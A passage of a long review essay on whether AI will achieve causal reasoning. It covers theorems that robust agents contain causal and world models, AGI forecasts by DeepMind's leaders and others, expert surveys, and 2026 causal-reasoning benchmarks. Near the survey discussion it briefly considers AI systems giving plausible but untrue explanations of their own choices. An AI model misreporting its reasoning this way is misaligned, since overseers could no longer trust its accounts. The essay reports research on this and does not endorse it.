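Now suppose the agent learns that the hospital has stopped giving the drug to anybody. The recovery rate will be 0.60, so a reserved bed would earn 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, and a good agent will not reserve one. Next, suppose the agent faces a gamble in which the patient is in the hospital without the drug with probability q, and with probability 1 − q something makes recovery impossible, so that a reserved bed is certain to earn one point. A reserved bed now earns −0.2q + (1 − q) points on average. This is positive when q is below 5/6, so a good agent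 reserves a bed below that value and stops above it. An observer who knows only the scoring rule can find this switching point and use it to calculate the recovery rate of 0.60.

If the hospital gives the drug to everybody instead, the switch comes at 5/7, which corresponds to a recovery rate of 0.70. The drug's true effect, 10 percentage points, can therefore be calculated from the agent's decisions about beds, even though nobody asked it about the drug. An agent that relied on the hospital's records would have expected a recovery rate of 0.48 without the drug, so it would have reserved the bed and lost 0.2 points per patient.

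In the full proof, Richens and Everitt repeat this procedure with other interventions to recover every causal link among the variables that affect the outcome, including variables the agent cannot see. The recovered model is exact if the agent is optimal. When the agent is slightly suboptimal, the model's errors grow in proportion to the agent's regret, and some weak links may be missing. They also prove the reverse, that a good causal model is enough for making good decisions under these changes.

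The theorem has several conditions. The best decision must depend on circumstances, since otherwise an agent could always do the same thing and learn nothing. The decision must not affect the environment, which is true of reserving a bed but not of prescribing a drug, though Richens and Everitt expect that a longer proof could remove this restriction. As in the causal hierarchy theorem, there are rare exceptions in which the numbers happen to cancel out. The most demanding condition is that the agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable. It knows which change has occurred, which makes the result stronger, because an agent that had to work out the change itself would need to know at least as much.

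### What the theorem leaves open

Both sides can use this result. It describes what a robust agent must already have learned, but Richens and Everitt say explicitly that it does not show that any training method will produce such an agent. Rewarding a system across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but the system still cannot learn one that its training data do not identify. Pearl could accept the proof and reply that a system stuck on the first rung will never be robust.

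The theorem also does not extend beyond the second rung. The model it recovers contains the causal links and their probabilities but not the exact equations. An agent could therefore handle every possible change to the hospital and still be unable to say whether the patient who recovered on the drug would have recovered without it.

A follow-up paper, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), considered an agent that stays in one environment but has to achieve many different goals there. It proved that such an agent must have learned a world model, meaning here a set of probabilities for what each action will lead to in each situation. The proof again relies on choices. For example, an observer could ask the agent to repeat an action 100 times and to commit at the start to aiming for either at most 30 successes or more than 30. A capable agent picks the likelier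 option. By varying the number 30, the observer can work out the probability of each success implied by the agent's behaviour.

The longer the goals an agent can achieve, the more accurate its world model has to be. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and the agent is at least 90% as likely as the best possible agent to achieve any goal. If it can do this for goals with 11 steps, its behaviour reveals the action's chance of success to within 0.24. With 101 steps, the margin falls to 0.07. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. In a small simulation with 20 situations and 5 actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

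They assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, which is rarely true outside games. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model.

A world model of this kind contains less causal knowledge than the one in the 2024 theorem. If two variables always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other. It needs that knowledge only when somebody changes the environment, for instance by holding up a barometer's needle. So a system that performs many new tasks in a familiar setting has shown less causal understanding than one that copes with an altered setting. The name can also mislead. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model"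 for many different things, including programs that generate video.

These results give reasonable grounds to expect that AI systems will acquire causal models as they become generally competent. Companies are training agents to carry out longer tasks in more varied settings, and an agent cannot become reliable at this without modelling what its actions do. If that is right, trends in what agents can do are also evidence about causal reasoning, and the extrapolations that Pearl's view rules out become informative. But the theorems do not show how fast this will happen, so dates have to come from individual forecasters.

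### Hassabis and the 1911 test

According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Demis Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and is now chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. His forecast is one of the most widely reported forecasts that AGI is near.

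Hassabis's definition of AGI is unusually demanding. In January 2026 he described it as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have, "and I mean all" (quoted in Marcus, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2026). It would have to be able to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, create a new genre of art, and match human physical skill. The following month he proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (The News International, *New AGI benchmark*, 2026). Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gives a variant in which the system has the knowledge of 1901 and must arrive at Einstein's 1905 discoveries.

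This forecast comes closer to causal theory-building than any other from a laboratory leader. In 1911 Newton's theory of gravity accurately predicted the motions of the planets, except for a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. More observations of the same kind would only have measured the drift more precisely. Einstein introduced the curvature of space and time, which was not in anybody's data, and a rule for how matter affects it. His theory accounted for the drift and correctly predicted how much the sun would bend starlight, which astronomers first measured in 1919. This resembles what Pearl wants from a machine investigating malaria, which would have to think of the mosquito as a possible cause before it could test that idea. The cut-off date also stops the system from reciting the answer.

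Still, the test leaves out parts of general causal reasoning and is also much harder in other ways. It requires no new experiments, and it doesn't measure whether a system can reason about individual cases or recognise that a question has no answer. Einstein's equations do not even label one quantity as the cause and another as the effect. Almost no human could pass the test, including people who reason very well about drugs and hospitals, so a system that failed might still be an excellent causal reasoner. A pass would also need some care to interpret, because by 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity is indistinguishable from acceleration, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces.

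Hassabis has for some time regarded inventing hypotheses as an ability AI lacks. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AI systems could prove existing conjectures but were far from inventing good ones. In April 2026 he listed the remaining problems as continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He did not list causal reasoning separately, so he presumably expects it to emerge as those problems are solved.

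### Other short forecasts

Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, separates two milestones that Hassabis combines. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he defines minimal AGI as able to do the cognitive tasks that most people can typically do, while full AGI also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. In December 2025 Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with his 2028 estimate for minimal AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

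To pass Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI, a system must first complete a broad set of ordinary human tasks. Teams of people with full access to it must then search for months without finding any weakness. A system that could not handle everyday causal questions would fail the second part. But most people would misread the hospital's table, so minimal AGI might misread it too. Full AGI is a better match for general causal reasoning and, by Legg's figures, would arrive in the early 2030s. Hassabis expects something similar by 2029, so although the two founders' headline dates look almost the same, they differ by several years on when comparable systems will arrive.

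The remaining forecasts have less to do with causal reasoning. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, or by early 2028 at the latest. The AI Futures Project, a research group, forecasts the year in which AI will fully automate coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group also forecasts superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November 2026 that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up AI research. Some executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had said that AGI already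 existed, which Legg called premature, according to CNA.

Superintelligence would include general causal reasoning by definition, but automated coding might not. Programs run quickly, give the same result each time and report their own errors, so an agent can learn what causes a crash by trying things out. An economist can't experiment this way to find out what caused a recession. Forecasters who expect automated coding to lead to all other abilities usually assume that automated researchers will solve the remaining problems and make any breakthrough that Pearl thinks is missing. They may well be right, but their dates for causal reasoning then depend on the speed of AI research rather than on evidence about causal reasoning itself.

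### Do laboratory leaders have a reason to give short dates?

Forecasts that AGI is near help AI companies raise money, recruit staff and attract governments' attention. Tom's Guide reports Hassabis as saying that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, noticed that in January 2026 Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, and a few months later he said "2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus agrees with the definition of AGI that Hassabis used in January and thinks nobody will reach it this decade.

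The motive is real, but it explains the forecasts less well than one might expect. In January 2025 Hassabis said three to five years (2028 to 2030). A year later he said five to ten (2031 to 2036), and by October 2026 he was back to 2028 or 2029. Google had as much reason to want a short date when he gave the longer forecast as when he gave the shorter ones. Legg's forecast predates the boom and has hardly changed. In The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, Hassabis recalls that Legg predicted in 2010 that AGI would take 20 years. Legg looked eccentric at the time because, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), the prevailing view was that AGI was 50 to 100 years away, if it was possible at all.

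People outside the companies have also predicted near dates and revised them in both directions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent in 2027. By the end of 2025 the group had moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports, and in mid-2026 it moved its dates slightly earlier. Its members do not sell AI, but they want people to take the risks seriously, and predicting a near date helps with that.

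Working at a laboratory is correlated with expecting AGI soon, but this rung-one fact doesn't show why. The job may shorten people's forecasts, through money or the influence of colleagues. The forecast may also come before the job, since people who already expected AGI soon had the most reason to found or join a laboratory, as Legg did. Laboratory staff also see unreleased systems, which might make their forecasts better informed. These explanations call for different corrections, so there is no standard number of years to add to a laboratory leader's date. The track record of such forecasts is a better guide, and Legg's, for 2028, will be among the first that can be checked.

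## The dates that surveys of researchers and forecasters give

Surveys collect forecasts from many people, most of whom have no AI company to promote, and they produce later dates than laboratory leaders give. The latest large survey of AI researchers gives a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist by 2042. In spring 2026, a panel of experts gave 2050 for a similar event. But respondents disagree far more than these dates suggest, and a small change in the question's wording can move the answer by half a century.

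### From eighteen interviews to thousands of questionnaires

For the book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 well-known figures in AI and asked each for the year by which they saw at least a 50% chance of AGI. Eighteen answered, and their mean was 2099. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200, while the other sixteen answered anonymously. Four of the eighteen dates were before 2050, and seven were after 2110. Pearl was one of the 23, but any date he gave is anonymous.

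Ford interviewed only eighteen people, whom he chose himself. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, instead writes to thousands of researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, with nearly the same questions each time. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest round, which took place in December 2024 but was not published until September 2026.

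| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance that machines do every task better | 50% chance that every occupation can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Over eight years, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Almost all of the change came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The forecast date moved by one year between the first and second surveys, which were six years apart, and by thirteen years between the second and third, which were fourteen months apart.

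Respondents changed their forecasts much less for particular tasks. Grace and colleagues compared 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys and found that the expected dates had moved earlier by one year on average, though eleven had moved later. Researchers therefore expected the end point much sooner, but most of the steps towards it at roughly the same time as before. Either they had come to think that the steps would follow each other faster, or they had not compared their answers about the steps with their answers about the end point.

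### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions the same group of AI experts and superforecasters, which it calls the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same post gives another definition, which requires a system to beat the best humans on "the vast majority" of such tasks.)

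The panelists forecast whether, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. If we multiply the experts' figures by 0.8 to account for this, the chance of agreement is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by 2057 and 60% by 2065. This calculation is rough because it combines median answers to separate questions, but it suggests that the typical expert considers AGI by 2050 slightly less likely than not.

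A forecast of when a panel will agree about AI is also different from a forecast about AI itself. Someone might expect a qualifying system in 2040 but expect colleagues to argue about it until 2045. The institute has had trouble with this distinction before. A discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, records a correction to its first report. The report had presented some answers as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted how many panelists would choose that description. In the corrected version, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose it.

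The panel's definition suits causal reasoning better than HLMI does in one respect. Epidemiology and economics are mainly non-physical occupations, and a professional at the 90th percentile in either would not mistake the 34-point gap in the hospital's records for the effect of the drug. But a system can fail one task in ten and still qualify, and those failures could include the hardest causal questions.

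### Whether current methods are enough

In a survey of 475 respondents published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This agrees with Pearl's view that a breakthrough is missing. The result is often cited as support for long timelines, but the question was about methods, and a respondent who answered "very unlikely" could still have expected new methods within a few years. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" include training by reinforcement learning on new kinds of task, which some people might consider a new method.

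The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in a smaller poll in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it was not trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. The median answer was therefore three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031.

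In the same poll, 52.4% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% thought that AGI already existed or would exist within five years. At least 18% of respondents must therefore have believed both. This suggests that some researchers think a breakthrough is needed and is close, which is compatible with Pearl's argument.

The poll is too small to compare with the larger surveys, and its definition of AGI is much looser. A language model that writes good essays on law, medicine and history might meet that definition without ever having planned an experiment.

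### The questions nearest to causal reasoning

The best match for general causal reasoning in any of these surveys is the virtual-world task, in which an AI has to discover a simulated world's equations by experiment. Respondents expected this to take 14.8 years in the 2016 survey and 10 years in a separate 2019 survey. In 2023, Grace and colleagues obtained around 250 estimates for each of 39 tasks, and the forecast for this one was 12 years. It was one of only six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years.

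The forecast dates for the virtual-world task are about 2031, 2029 and 2035, while the expected date for HLMI moved earlier, from 2061 to 2047. The expected gap between the two therefore shrank from thirty years in 2016 to twelve in 2023. The expected wait for the task itself hardly changed, although seven years passed between the first and last surveys. Researchers may have learned that the task was harder than they had thought. It may also be that people tend to say "ten to fifteen years" about a problem that looks difficult but not hopeless, whenever they are asked.

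Respondents were not asked when AI will reach general causal reasoning, but these answers can be used to estimate a date. A system that could choose useful experiments in any unfamiliar domain could presumably do so in a simulated world, so a consistent respondent should expect general causal reasoning no earlier than the virtual-world task. As noted earlier, they should also expect human-level causal reasoning no later than HLMI. The 2023 figures give a range from 2035 to 2047.

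The upper end is probably too late for a system that only has to match people, because HLMI also includes physical work. For example, respondents thought that installing the electrical wiring in a new house was 17 years away, and that task has little to do with causal reasoning. But if "general" means more reliable than most people, the upper end could be too early. The lower end depends on the 12-year forecast and has all the same weaknesses.

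Other tasks in the survey involve some causal reasoning. To write a good machine-learning paper, a researcher usually has to remove or change one part of a system at a time and see what happens, which is a rung-two activity. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to replicate such a paper in 12 years and to research and write one in 19, or by about 2042. Asked which existing occupations would be among the last to become automatable, they most often named those in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the life, physical and social sciences (77). These answers fit the view that discovering causes will be one of the later abilities to arrive, though researchers may overestimate how hard their own jobs are.

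Explaining a decision is closer to rung three, because a true explanation implies what would have led to a different choice. One task was to explain a machine's moves in a computer game in a way that a layperson would find concise and complete. This is a low standard, because a false explanation can satisfy a layperson. Respondents in 2016 thought this was about ten years away, and respondents in 2023 expected it within ten years.

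The 2023 survey also asked about a higher standard, whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Grace and colleagues report that 61% of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely, and 20% thought it likely or very likely. The median respondent gave even odds that at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. These answers are weak evidence about causal reasoning in general, because an AI system might reason very well about how drugs affect patients and still misreport its own workings. They do show that researchers expect AI systems to give plausible explanations many years before true ones.

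### Disagreement, doubt and wording

The spread in the survey results has several causes. To separate them, we need respondents' original answers, before anyone fitted curves to them. Tom Adamczewski published those answers for the 2023 survey in a reanalysis for AI Impacts.

Researchers disagree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. Among those asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20. But 15% said 7 years or less, and 15% said 50 or more, so the middle 70% of answers correspond to dates from about 2030 to 2073.

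Each researcher is also unsure. The same respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10% chance and a 90% chance of HLMI, and the median answers were 5 and 50 years, or 2028 and 2073. This range is about as wide as the range of disagreement between respondents. Even if everyone agreed with the typical respondent, the date would still be uncertain by several decades.

Most respondents underestimate how much they disagree. When asked how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from those of a typical AI researcher, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Some of the disagreement is related to respondents' backgrounds. Those who earned their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and nobody has established why.

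Differences in question wording account for much of the remaining spread. AI Impacts asked some respondents for a year and others for a probability. It also asked some about "every task" and others about all occupations. The table gives the median answer to each version in 2023.

| | Years until a 50% chance | Probability by a set date |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 50% within 40 years |
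| Every occupation | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

All of these answers came from the same kind of researcher in the same month. The top left answer implies that machines will probably overtake human workers within a typical respondent's career, while the bottom right answer implies only a 10% chance of this in the next 50 years.

The difference between the rows is hard to justify. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than humans to exist for several generations without taking over people's jobs. He suspects that they chose not to think very hard about it. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they cannot explain it. They note that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They also suggest that some respondents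 may have answered the question about occupations by predicting when employers would adopt AI, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible.

Before answering about all occupations, respondents also had to consider four specific ones, including surgeons and truck drivers, and name an occupation likely to be among the last. This may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. If so, the later date is the more carefully considered one, and the date usually given in headlines is too early. If respondents were instead thinking of adoption, the later date is an answer to a different question. The survey data cannot show which explanation is right.

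The tasks version is the more natural choice for causal reasoning, since working out a drug's effect is a task, not a job. It is also the version that most people quote. Adamczewski looked at seven academic works that cited either date from the 2023 survey, and found that six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. AI Impacts has encouraged this. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), which announced the second survey's results, gives the date for tasks as the headline, with a note in brackets that leaving out the other question makes it biased.

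### What pooling hides

AI Impacts combines the respondents' curves into one date by averaging probabilities instead of years, because a few people name years in the extremely distant future. When respondents in 2023 said how long it would take to reach a 50% chance that all occupations could be automated, the mean answer was about 784,000 years.

Averaging probabilities avoids this problem but hides how much the researchers disagree. The average is 50% if ten researchers each give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but it is also 50% if five of them give 95% and the other five give 5%. In the first case, the researchers are waiting for evidence that nobody has yet. In the second, all ten are confident but half are badly wrong, and it would be worth finding out what each half knows or assumes.

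Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations and found that the median respondent gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048. A quarter of the respondents gave less than 1%, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the median was 80%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 25% to 100%. The answers about occupations alone formed two clusters for 2080 and 2100, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so an average falls between them, where there are few respondents.

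An average of probabilities also barely reflects how confident the sceptics are. In Adamczewski's example, two forecasters give probabilities of 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%. If the first forecaster lowers theirs tenfold, to 0.1%, the average only falls to 5.05%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead would cut the result from 3.2% to 1.0%. But that method fails on the survey data, because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the result whatever everyone else answered.

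The published charts can add to the confusion because the narrow band around the pooled curve shows only how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. The band became thinner in 2023 because the survey had 2,778 respondents, even though opinions had not converged. A band containing 95% of the individual respondents' curves would cover almost the entire chart.

Analysts can therefore get very different dates from the same answers. The published dates from the 2023 survey were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Adamczewski gave both questions equal weight and used the median instead of the mean, which produced a combined date of 2073. He was not confident that the median was the better choice, and he recommended quoting two points on the curve (20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103) instead of a single year.

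### How much weight the dates can bear

The best argument for taking the surveys seriously is how AI Impacts chose its respondents. It invited authors from a list of conferences and journals, offered them payment, and revealed little about the subject beforehand, so it did not select them for their opinions. Only 7.6% of the respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so the sample does not consist mainly of enthusiasts. The respondents know the technology, and few of them gain anything from a particular answer. AI Impacts also repeats its questions, so a change in the date reflects a change of opinion rather than wording.

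Grace and colleagues add that the average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate. This works when people make different mistakes, because an estimate that is too early cancels one that is too late. Surveying more people does not correct a mistake that they all make. The thirteen-year shift after ChatGPT suggests that AI researchers share many of their mistakes, since a large part of the field was surprised at the same time and in the same direction.

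The most common objection is the low response rate. Nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 did not reply. This matters only if those who replied hold different views from those who did not. AI Impacts found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part in 2023 as the average person it contacted. But most groups responded at similar rates, and Grace and colleagues found no sign of a bias large enough to change the main results.

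A more serious problem is that some researchers never received an invitation. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to invite. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies. So the surveys probably give later dates than a sample of the whole field would, though nobody knows by how much.

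Groups that specialise in forecasting AI give much earlier dates. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The 2023 respondents expected AI to need until 2042 just to research and write one good machine-learning paper. Lifland and colleagues had three more years of evidence, but they are a small group who work together. Sarma and colleagues place the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power between these extremes, in the 2030s.

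Another objection is that knowing how to build AI systems does not make someone good at forecasting them. The respondents' sensitivity to wording supports this, since a skilled forecaster should give the same answer to two versions of one question. The expert panel is a partial check because it also includes superforecasters. Their median date was only three years earlier than the experts', so skill at forecasting other subjects makes little difference to the date. It may not improve accuracy either. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months even more than AI experts had.

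The definitions are a further weakness, and they cannot explain the differences between the surveys. The panel's AGI needs no physical skill, may fail a tenth of the tasks in each job, and may cost five times as much as a person. HLMI must do everything better and more cheaply than people, including physical work such as wiring. The panel's event is much easier in these respects, so it should come first. Its other conditions are stricter, since the system must be on sale, must beat a professional at the 90th percentile, and must convince most of the panel. But these conditions seem unlikely to outweigh the physical work, and the panel still gave a date eight years later than the researchers did, after seeing sixteen more months of progress.

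## How well the AI systems of 2026 answer interventional and counterfactual questions

The two views differ first on how much causal reasoning AI systems can already do. During 2026 researchers tested systems on all three rungs, and scores ranged from almost perfect to no better than a coin toss. Much of this variation comes from differences between the tests. The best systems do very well on questions that contain all the information needed to answer them. They are worse at judging how certain their answers are, and the systems tested so far are poor at discovering causes on their own.

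### An exam with fresh data and unanswerable questions

CausalDS, Leban and colleagues' benchmark of invented stories and data, comes closest to the work of a human analyst because a system has to write and run programs to find the answer. In one story, farmers in a dry region receive a subsidy for irrigating their land. Whether a farmer irrigates depends on the subsidy and on how easily water passes through the soil. Irrigation and soil both affect erosion, but nobody has measured the soil. The system has to say which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating irrigation's effect on erosion, or reply that the effect is not identifiable.

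The subsidy makes it easy to go wrong here. It affects erosion only by changing who irrigates, so it is what statisticians call an instrument. Economists often use instruments to estimate effects, but they need a further assumption to do so, such as that irrigation does the same damage in every field. The story includes no such assumption, so the effect is not identifiable. Leban and colleagues found that the most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it was not, usually because the story contained an instrument.

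Twelve systems each took two exams three times. The realistic exam has 100 tasks, in a mix based on real datasets. The hard exam has 200 tasks, mostly about identifiability, bias, and interventional and counterfactual effects, and it replaces some important variables with several noisy measurements of each. Some tasks are graded right or wrong, and for some of these the right answer is to abstain. Others require a number, and for those the table gives the median error relative to the scale of the quantity.

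| System | Right-or-wrong tasks passed, realistic exam | Same, hard exam | Numerical error, realistic exam | Same, hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% | 0.084 | 0.155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% | 0.103 | 0.125 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% | 0.080 | 0.121 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 64.5% | 0.140 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% | 0.223 | 0.437 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% | 0.267 | 1.022 |

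OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the right-or-wrong tasks on the realistic exam, while the other eleven systems passed between 59% and 81%. There were only about 34 such tasks, so each is worth about three percentage points, but Astra got 32 of them right on all three attempts. The pass rates combine the three rungs, so they do not show how well any system did on counterfactuals alone.

Astra also passed the most right-or-wrong tasks on the hard exam, but it came fourth overall because it was weak at stating how uncertain its estimates were. Some tasks required a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. On both exams, the systems' ranges contained it less often than that. In three quarters of the misses, the range was centred close to the true value but was too narrow.

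Every system could work out from a story which variables influenced which, but knowing when to abstain was much harder. Leban and colleagues report that systems that answered nearly every identifiable question correctly abstained on only about half of the unidentifiable ones. Such a system would sometimes give the hospital a confident figure for the drug's effect when nobody had recorded severity.

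The results also show fast but uneven progress. On the hard exam, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, passed 69% of the tasks, while Astra passed 90%. But Kimi K3, a Chinese model, passed fewer tasks than its predecessor on both exams. Claude Fable 5.1 passed many more tasks than an older Claude model on the hard exam but fewer on the realistic one, where safety filters blocked some of its answers.

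A system can also abstain too often. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, tested models on 454 short cases written by experts. On the counterfactual cases, GPT-5.2 called the claim "conditional", meaning that it depended on missing information, 92% of the time. It correctly rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, while the much older GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75%. This is a step backwards only if the answer key is right that those cases give enough information to reject the claim. Many counterfactual questions about individuals have no single answer, as with the patient who recovered on the drug, and "conditional" is then the correct response.

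Chang then added a judge that could not see the correct answers and rejected any reply that did not follow from the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.2 hedged less and its judgments improved, so it had apparently worked out more than its first replies showed.

### Passages, photographs and imaginary histories

CausalDS has no human scores in its main results, but METER (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does. METER contains 4,145 short passages, each with three five-option multiple-choice questions. One passage is about a heart patient whose blocked artery went untreated for four hours. Its questions are what caused the lack of blood flow, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether finding the blockage earlier would have reduced the damage.

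| | Causes in the text | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with examples in the prompt | 93.3% | 84.7% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Models nearly match people at finding causes stated in a passage, but fall 18 points behind them on counterfactuals. The first column measures reading comprehension, since the passage states the cause, so it doesn't correspond to association, the first rung of Pearl's ladder.

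Some of the decline may come from how Li and colleagues made the questions. The answers in the first column come from existing datasets of causes and effects, while Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers in the other two columns and people edited them. A model's draft can contain hidden assumptions. In the heart example, the expected answer is that earlier detection would have reduced the damage, which is true only if the doctors would have acted on it. Still, people agreed with the expected answers 91% of the time, so bad questions cannot explain most of the gap.

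The wrong answers suggest a problem with reading as well as with causal reasoning. In half of its counterfactual errors, Gemini 3 Flash chose an option containing information that the passage did not support. When Li and colleagues put the relevant sentences into the prompt separately, scores on counterfactuals rose by 4.6 points. Model size mattered more on the higher rungs. The Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters both scored 87% on finding stated causes, but on counterfactuals the larger model scored 61% and the smaller one 43%. So scale helped with counterfactuals about text, where the causal hierarchy theorem sets no limit. Google and OpenAI have released several models newer than those in the table, so the gap between models and people may be smaller now.

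Gao, Wu and Chang (2026), in *CCRV-Bench*, asked similar questions about photographs, such as what would happen to an object if somebody removed its support. They then made the questions or answers more demanding without changing the photographs. GPT-5.5's average score fell from 89.3 to 79.0, and its score on questions about interventions fell from 94.2 to 76.6.

The four added demands had very different effects. GPT-5.5 scored 77.0 when labels such as "Node_A" replaced the names of the objects, 75.5 when it also had to give an object's position in the picture, and 65.7 when it had to answer within a strict word limit. Its score rose to 97.7 when the question included a false statement that it had to correct. The word limit lowered the score most, but this may be because a short answer leaves out a step for which the markers give credit. The labels are better evidence about causal reasoning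 because they remove only the associations that come with a familiar name, although a model may also lose points for matching a label to the wrong object.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 before the changes but 19 points lower after them, so ordinary questions can fail to reveal large differences between models. The exact scores may be somewhat unreliable, since GPT-5.1 both wrote the questions and marked the answers. In a check of 280 answers, human markers agreed with GPT-5.1 77.5% of the time on whether an answer was completely right.

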